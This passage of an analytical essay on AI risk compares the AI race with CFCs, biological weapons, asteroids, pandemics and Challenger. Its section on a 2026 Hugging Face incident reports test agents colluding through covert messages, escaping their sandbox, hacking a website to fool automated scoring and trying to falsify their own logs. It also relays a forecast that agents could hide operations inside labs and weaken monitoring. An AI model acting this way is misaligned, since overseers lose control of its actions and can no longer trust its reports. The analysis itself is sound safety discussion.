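The break-even point is about 2.5%. If the remaining labs became more dangerous than that, the departure would have made things worse. They might become more dangerous, since they could hire the departing lab's staff and rent its chips. But a leading company that gave up a fortune out of fear might alarm governments into regulating the rest. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger.

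A lab that is safer than its rivals reduces the total risk less by leaving than a rival would. If its own risk is only 0.5%, its departure lowers the total from 8.2% to 7.8%, and an increase in each rival's risk from 2% to just over 2.1% would cancel that reduction.

A lab that stays and brings the others down to 1.5% achieves almost exactly as much as one that leaves. This is roughly what Anthropic says it is trying to do. Amodei (2026) calls it a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race. He considers even Anthropic's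 standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, a lab that stays could raise its rivals' risk instead of lowering it.

Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because builders can change the odds. The example allows for that, since each lab's percentage depends on how it behaves. The assumption that the risks are independent is more doubtful. If all five labs use similar methods with the same hidden flaw, they may fail together. If they always fail together, the total risk is 2% however many labs there are, so one lab leaving doesn't lower it, though all of them stopping would still remove the danger.

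Suppose also that a sixth lab, in an authoritarian country, has a 4% risk and refuses to join. The total risk would be 13.2% if all six labs continued and 4% if the other five stopped. Even an incomplete stop would make a catastrophe much less likely. But it could also leave an authoritarian government as the only one with superintelligence, which Amodei fears as a different kind of disaster. People can agree on all the numbers above and still disagree about whether the five should stop, because they weigh those two dangers differently.

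### Technologies that people have slowed or given up

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that restraint is far more common than talk of inevitability suggests. Grace lists technologies that probably have substantial economic value but have been held back out of concern for safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, new recreational drugs, and the cloning and genetic modification of humans. Countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification, even though they have no treaty against it and might gain a competitive advantage. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

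Grace adds that economic forces are often weaker than people assume. In 1930, bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Alexander Fleming had noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Matthijs Maas, who compiled the 55 analogies for AI, has also collected cases of restraint, including governments that began work on nuclear weapons and then gave up. Sweden abandoned its programme in the 1960s, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today.

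These lists refute the claim that people always build whatever is possible and profitable. We can't use them to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has a complete list of the technologies people have tried to stop. Many of the entries are only delays. In 1974, leading biologists called for a moratorium on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules, and the research went ahead. Even a delay could be worth having for AI, though.

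Restraint can also be a mistake. According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A ban on AI might similarly lead to deaths by delaying medical research.

Grace argues that a machine likely to destroy the world has no value to its makers, so nobody has a strong economic incentive to build it. People avoid eating sand without a treaty because they know they would not enjoy it. But AI builders don't see their product this way. Someone who expects a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 98% chance of enormous wealth may well go ahead. Builders would hold back without a treaty only if they became convinced that the danger was very high.

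### How the world gave up CFCs

The most successful case of restraint concerns chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Thomas Midgley, who had earlier led the work on leaded petrol, developed them as refrigerants in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. CFCs were not poisonous and did not burn, and manufacturers later put them in air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam. The chemical company DuPont became the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world's supply.

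In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then loses that oxygen atom in another reaction and can react with more ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

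This was a prediction, and nobody had yet measured any loss caused by CFCs. The industry called the theory unproven. In 1975, DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. That was fairly easy, because other propellants and hand pumps were cheap. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners was harder. DuPont looked for alternatives, but largely shelved the work around 1980, when the prospect of further regulation faded. The alternatives would have cost more than CFCs, so without regulation hardly anyone would have bought them. World production of CFCs began to rise again.

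In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to share research on the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. The loss was far worse than anyone had predicted, though scientists had not yet established that CFCs were the cause.

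DuPont announced in September 1986 that it would support international limits on CFCs, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. A year later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then required richer countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s, with ten extra years for poorer countries. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country could not profit by refusing to sign and selling to those that had.

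DuPont still resisted a complete ban. In early March 1988, its chief executive told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and that CFCs were mainly responsible for the Antarctic hole. Within days, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether.

The science clearly mattered, but DuPont also had commercial reasons to change sides. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. They were a cheap commodity that many companies could make, whereas the substitutes were harder to make and would sell for several times as much. DuPont was well placed to develop them, but few customers would buy them while CFCs remained available. An American ban alone would have given DuPont's European competitors an advantage, whereas a treaty would bind them too. Historians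 disagree about how much each reason counted. Most of the work of developing substitutes was still to come in 1986, so DuPont was not simply seeking a law to help it sell a product it already had.

Governments tightened the treaty repeatedly. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries switch, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. World CFC production fell from more than a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost none by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

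### A ban that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had already given up its programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and its leaders doubted that germs would be much use in a war.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

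The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Soviet Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise. The first senior scientist to reveal the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

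The treaty may still have done some good, since most countries have never built such weapons. But it could not restrain a government that wanted them and could hide the work.

### How AI compares

Three features explain much of the difference between the CFC treaty and the Soviet case: whether people had a substitute, whether outsiders could detect cheating, and whether armed forces wanted the technology.

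| Technology | Substitute | Could outsiders detect cheating? | Military value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Other chemicals | Yes, by sampling the air | Low | Almost gone |
| Gene-edited babies | Embryo screening, for many couples | Partly | Low | Very rare |
| Soviet biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Hardly at all | High, in Soviet leaders' view | Secret expansion |
| Superintelligence | Today's AI and specialized systems | Partly | Potentially enormous | Undecided |

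A company that stopped trying to build superintelligence could keep selling its existing models, as DuPont kept selling refrigerants. Those models already do a lot of useful work, and specialized systems for medicine or engineering could do more. But neither would satisfy investors who have paid for something much more powerful, or a general who expects the enemy to have it.

Cheating on an AI agreement would probably be easier to detect than a secret germ laboratory and harder to detect than a secret CFC factory. CFC production can be detected from emissions in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. Training the largest AI models takes huge data centres full of specialized chips,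 which are difficult to hide. But an inspector outside a data centre could not tell whether the chips were being used to serve customers or to design a more powerful model.

AI seems to differ most from CFCs in its military value. Governments have sometimes limited weapons they badly wanted, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. They could count each other's missile silos from satellites, and each side kept enough missiles to deter the other. Unlike most weapons, a misaligned superintelligence would not obey the army that built it. If generals on both sides came to believe that theirs would be misaligned, it would lose its military value and their countries would have a shared reason to stop. At present, leaders are more likely to think that their own would obey.

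### Amodei changes his mind about slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asks for a slowdown, eight months after he called a substantial one untenable. He gives two reasons. The first is that since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face incident in July. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over computers across the entire internet.

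He had seen little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023 because, in his view, the value of a pause depended on what people would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone in a sophisticated way or carry out serious cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers could observe such behaviour directly, and he thought even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

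The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, partly because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.
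3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that each side is complying.

For the third step, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release. The hardest would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers, and argued that a country gives up little strategic advantage by going "only somewhat fast" instead of "extremely fast".

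Amodei distinguishes pacing from halting. Under pacing, companies would keep training models and making technical progress, but they would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. In his November essay he still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that people can build AI safely, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that the benefits are too great to give up. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

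So Amodei has changed his mind about speed but not about stopping, which is consistent if the danger comes mainly from moving too fast. Yet once he accepts that rivals might agree to a speed limit, and that outsiders could check it, part of his case against a full stop weakens. Inspectors who can verify that a lab is not using its newest model to build the next one could probably also verify that it is not training a next one at all. The remaining obstacle is that countries and companies would give up much more by stopping than by slowing down.

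### Rivals, the White House and critics

Altman called the proposal for outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, without waiting for a new law or an exemption from competition rules. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, agreed that development needs to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported Amodei within hours, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Nvidia sells the chips that every AI company needs, so a slowdown might reduce its sales with no benefit in return.

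President Trump was much less receptive. On 13 September he accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said he did not want to give up America's lead over China (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He then called the risks a hoax and said he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

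Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that when Anthropic proposed slowing the race, it was winning and preparing to sell shares. Because a speed limit can benefit the company in the lead, someone other than Amodei should write the rules, and Amodei does ask for laws and outside inspection. That benefit is a poor reason to reject a speed limit, though, since the limit could reduce the danger no matter who profits from it.

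The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks pacing is far too timid. He compares the AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In September he wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow down to about 50, when the driver needs to stop. The comparison is a good one if nobody can tell where the danger begins. Amodei would reply that today's models let researchers foresee some of what is coming, and that slowing down gives them more time to study it, so the two disagree mainly about how much researchers can foresee.

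### What companies and governments have agreed

On 30 November, Amodei announced steps that Anthropic would take on its own. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved.

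He also asked Congress to impose rules on every company near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block a model, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A waiting period would limit recursive self-improvement, and companies could not train or deploy models whose abilities had outpaced their safeguards.

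Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic's own is 14 days, less than a quarter as long. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that he should have put the car's new speed at 85 kilometres an hour. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Waiting 14 days for each would add at most 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, much closer to the extra year or two that Amodei said could make a large difference.

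We would expect this gap from the five-lab example. A company that waits 90 days alone may lose its lead to rivals that don't wait, while a law would delay them all equally. That explains why Anthropic chose a short period, but it also means the short period does little to reduce the danger unless others copy it. A day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models.

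Amodei's first step has made the most progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, and has since found that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

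OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they also set dates in January for control standards and reviews by their boards.

| Amodei's step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Under way at Anthropic, more limited at OpenAI, with auditors due at six companies |
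| Limits agreed among companies in democracies | None, though Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait alone |
| Agreements with authoritarian governments | A hotline between the United States and China for reporting incidents, but no limit on development |

None of these agreements obliges a company to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic now share data on how fast their models are improving, but they disagree about how to measure it and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026). Governments were in a similar position on ozone in March 1985, when they had agreed to share research but had not set limits. They agreed on limits at Montreal thirty months later. There may be less time to agree on limits for AI, since Amodei thought in September that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

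## Warning signs: what would be seen before a catastrophe

Governments agreed to limit CFCs only after scientists had found that ozone was disappearing over Antarctica. Many people hope for a similar sign before an AI catastrophe, and the sign they expect depends partly on what they compare AI to. Someone who compares it to an asteroid expects experts to announce a danger and then measure it more and more exactly. Someone who compares it to a pandemic expects a few early cases and then very little time to respond. Someone who compares it to a faulty machine expects near misses, which its operators will see first and may have reasons to play down.

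### The asteroid that missed

On 27 December 2024, a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid about 60 metres across, as ScienceBlog's *Webb Rules Out Moon Impact by Near-Earth Asteroid in 2032* recounts. It had passed the Earth two days earlier and was already moving away. The asteroid, named 2024 YR4, was large enough to destroy a city, and astronomers calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

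The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories and space agencies, sent the United Nations a formal warning. The procedure was more than ten years old, but nobody had used it before, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. The asteroid was briefly the most dangerous discovered in 20 years, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*.

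Astronomers rate asteroid threats from 0 to 10 on the Torino scale, which combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. A rating of 0 means no real danger, and ratings of 8 to 10 mean a collision is certain. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached 3, which means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Only Apophis, a much larger asteroid discovered in 2004, has rated higher. It briefly reached 4, but astronomers have since ruled out an impact for at least a century.

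The estimate for 2024 YR4 rose because astronomers learned more about the asteroid's path, which stayed the same. Suppose they know only that on a certain day an asteroid will be somewhere on a line 100 Earth-widths long, and that the Earth lies on this line. If every position is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 1%. Better measurements might shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If it isn't, the chance drops to zero. Of every 100 asteroids with a 3% chance of hitting us, about 97 will miss, often after the estimate has risen.

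By 24 February 2025, new observations had reduced NASA's estimate of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth to 0.004%, and its Torino rating to 0. A 4.3% chance remained that it would hit the Moon. Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again, but the James Webb Space Telescope observed it twice in February 2026. NASA (2026) announced in March that the asteroid would pass about 21,200 kilometres above the lunar surface. The same observations ruled out any collision with the Earth in the next 100 years, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026).

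Nobody had a reason to hide data while astronomers worked out whether the asteroid would hit Earth. Observatories around the world publish their measurements, and NASA and ESA calculate the odds of an impact separately, so others would soon notice if an agency withheld its findings.

Astronomers found the asteroid 2024 YR4 only after it had passed Earth. In 2013 a rock about 20 metres across arrived from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes could not see it, and exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. About 1,500 people needed medical treatment. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit et al., 2026) points out that small asteroids quickly become too faint for telescopes on the ground, so observations may end before astronomers know whether one will hit.

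Nobody can calculate the danger from AI the way astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid impact, and much of the evidence belongs to the companies that build AI. Someone who compares AI to an asteroid may overlook this and wait for an official body to announce that the danger has passed some threshold.

### Why pandemics give less notice

Health agencies look for new diseases in several ways. Doctors report unusual illnesses, hospitals count patients with fever or breathing trouble, and laboratories compare the genes of the germs they find. Some cities also test sewage, because infected people can shed a virus before they feel ill, or without ever feeling ill.

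The agencies need to find an outbreak while it is small. Suppose 100 people have a new virus and the number of cases doubles every three days. It will reach a million in about 40 days. If an agency doesn't notice until there are 10,000 cases, it has about 20 days left before there are a million.

Reports also lag behind infections. If an outbreak doubles every three days and a new infection takes 12 days to appear in the official count, the outbreak doubles four times during the delay, so about 16 people have caught the virus for every one counted. Officials who wait until the count looks alarming will act far too late.

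Unlike astronomers, the people who first see an outbreak may be afraid to report it. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told colleagues in a private chat about patients with an illness like SARS. Police made Li sign a statement admitting to spreading rumours. On 11 January 2020 a team in Shanghai published the virus's genetic sequence, and the authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day.

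The pandemic comparison suggests acting on small signs, which is sensible for software that can copy itself. Outsiders eventually notice a new virus whatever officials do, because it makes people ill in many places. But an AI company may be the only one who can see what happens on its own computers.

### How damage came to seem normal

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through one of the joints.

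Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, and found more after later flights. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned in a memo that the problem could lead to deaths. On the evening before Challenger's launch, Boisjoly and other engineers advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers.

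The evidence linking cold to O-ring damage was stronger than it looked that evening, because the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, some of which had launched in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also looked at flights without damage. It found that all four launches at about 17°C or below had damaged the rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer launches. *Challenger* launched at about 2°C.

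After years of studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA had gradually come to accept damage its designers had never expected. She calls this the *normalization of deviance*, and she rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules and gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. The designers had expected no damage at all, so the first damaged O-ring surprised them. They studied it, decided that the joint had a large enough safety margin, and accepted the risk. When a later flight did slightly more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Each step looked reasonable to the people taking it, and every safe return seemed to confirm their judgment.

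The 24 safe flights before this one were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, because a very dangerous shuttle could easily have had the same record. If every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of completing all 24 safely would still have been 0.96 to the power of 24, or 38%.

Vaughan also found that the organization's structure kept information from people without anyone having to lie, which she calls *structural secrecy*. The senior officials who gave final approval for the launch, for example, did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected the night before.

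NASA later made a similar mistake with foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. Foam had often hit the spacecraft, and the crews had always come home. In 2003 a piece made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing, and seven more people died.

### What silence is worth

The less likely an AI company is to disclose accidents, the less an outsider can conclude about the safety of its systems from having heard of none.

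Suppose 50 of 100 systems are dangerous, but we don't know which. Each dangerous system produces one incident, and the safe ones produce none. If companies disclose 90% of incidents, we will hear about 45 of the dangerous systems. The other 55 systems will have no disclosed incident, and 5 of them, or 9%, will be dangerous. If companies disclose only 20% of incidents, 90 systems will have no disclosed incident, and 40 of them, or 44%, will be dangerous.

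| Share of incidents disclosed | Chance that a system is dangerous, if we hear nothing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 0% | 50% |

The assumption that a dangerous system always produces an incident is optimistic, because a system might behave well until it could do great damage. If only half of the dangerous systems produced an incident beforehand, hearing of no incidents would leave the estimate at 35%, even with 90% disclosure, because the other half would have no incident to disclose.

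### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to send each other messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data.

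Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 that joined the attack. The incident did resemble an outbreak in how quickly it grew. The first message appeared on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 agents were taking part within a few hours.

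The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring of their tests worked, so they could fool it. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small trials of this. Their written reasoning was about deceiving the scoring program, not people, but people rely on the same records to find out what agents have done.

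OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that there had been signs for two months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left each other messages and reached the internet | A team noticed some of this, but the leaders of incident response did not yet understand its significance in early July |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents using an improvised message board | Staff on call let the test continue |
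| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system | Took the system offline and added protections |
| 7 July | | Resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity | Stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face |

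California's lawsuit disputes how OpenAI learned of the attack, but the company itself accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Much of this resembles the pattern Vaughan described. Staff saw agents doing something they were not supposed to do, judged it tolerable and carried on, while the people who could have connected the signs did not have all of them. Training may have added to the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that models sometimes earned rewards after using unintended methods, which can make a model more likely to use them again. But OpenAI had only about two months to consider the signs, compared with the more than four years NASA had to consider its O-rings. OpenAI also took its own compromised system offline the day staff discovered the break-in.

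### How the public found out

Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to the police and other authorities, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether OpenAI came forward because investigators were likely to find out anyway, and if so, how many similar incidents nobody has heard about. Mowshowitz thinks it was very lucky that the agents attacked another company, because otherwise the public would not know about the failures inside OpenAI.

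An incident that harms an outsider is much harder to keep quiet. Suppose companies disclose 90% of incidents that harm outsiders but only 20% of the rest, and that one incident in ten harms an outsider. They would then disclose 27% of all incidents, and hearing nothing would lower a 50% estimate that an incident had happened only to 42%. These percentages are invented, but events after July suggest that silence had been weak evidence. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

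OpenAI was slow to explain what had happened but eventually gave a detailed account. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that two days after OpenAI's announcement, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day Wijk and colleagues published theirs. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail.

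Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and said they had noted anything important that it removed. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and agreed to only seven questions. They could not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

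The six-day investigation gave a good account of what the agents did but did not establish whether they would do it again. METR wants future investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and to check whether a company's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that this could take weeks or months.

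### A warning shot, a blunder or a cyber problem

OpenAI's public account called the incident a "warning shot", according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows what a larger failure could look like.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, goes further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but hundreds had worked together, and some had risked failing their own tasks to help the others. To Cotra, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier.

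Cotra expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over its research. Later agents could conceal their activity better, so Cotra is not sure that people will get another warning this clear.

The 50% figure is an impression, because nobody has a way to measure how far we are from a takeover. The forecast about hidden operations is more specific but hard to check. If nobody finds one by the spring of 2027, that might be because none exists or because the agents hid it well.

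Other people see the incident mainly as a blunder by OpenAI. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls the tests negligent, saying that OpenAI took a fairly common technology, removed restrictions, added dangerous features and ran it behind poor barriers. Newport compares this to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest.

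Amodei thinks the incident shouldn't be dismissed as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Those incidents are good evidence against blaming OpenAI alone, but weaker evidence against blaming carelessness, since several companies in a race can all be careless.

Newport also thinks the attack shows that the real danger from these companies is "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". The damage in July was limited to computers, and nobody was hurt. But Newport's argument depends on the companies being many breakthroughs away from superintelligence, and they report that AI is already speeding up their research. Amodei replies that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe.

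The incident could be all three. Better tests would help show which matters most. If agents obey the rules once companies isolate them properly and give them tasks they can finish, carelessness was probably the main cause. If they still look for ways around the rules, the problem is in how companies train them, and stronger barriers will contain it only until they fail.

### No fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that people waiting for an unmistakable sign of danger from AI will never get one.

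The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When students sat in groups of three, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. If each student in a group had been as likely to act as a student alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups. Of the students who sat with two actors pretending not to care, 10% reported it.

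Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish. Each student glances at the others, sees that they look calm, and stays calm too. He writes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, yet people find it easy to respond to an alarm because everyone then knows they can leave without embarrassment. He expected no event to do the same for AI.

In *Beyond fire alarms*, a reply to Yudkowsky, Grace (2021) accepts that people tend to be less cautious when others are watching but doubts that alarms work as he says. People often ignore real fire alarms, and in one experiment they went on filling in a questionnaire while an alarm rang. Grace also suspects that something broader than embarrassment keeps people from responding. If so, it matters less whether AI ever has a fire alarm, because people can come to act on a danger without one.

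The events of 2026 support parts of both arguments. The reports on the Hugging Face incident appeared in late August, and Mowshowitz complained that most newspapers had covered them briefly or not at all. Less than two weeks later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning. Colleagues publicly agreed, and within days Amodei had called for a slowdown with support from several rivals. Coxon's posts contained much less new evidence than the reports. They seem to have prompted others to speak, like the first student standing up in the smoky room, which fits Yudkowsky's account of why people stay quiet.

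But that also shows that people can start to act without an alarm that everyone accepts. President Trump was still calling the risks a hoax that month, yet it had become much less embarrassing for a chief executive to ask for a slowdown.

### Do warning shots change anything?

A warning is only useful if people respond to it well. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, doubted that governments would, because they had just seen what Covid-19 could do and, in Soares's view, were still not doing what was needed to prevent a worse pandemic.

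*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) makes a similar complaint. Covid caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, but governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor sewage or clean indoor air.

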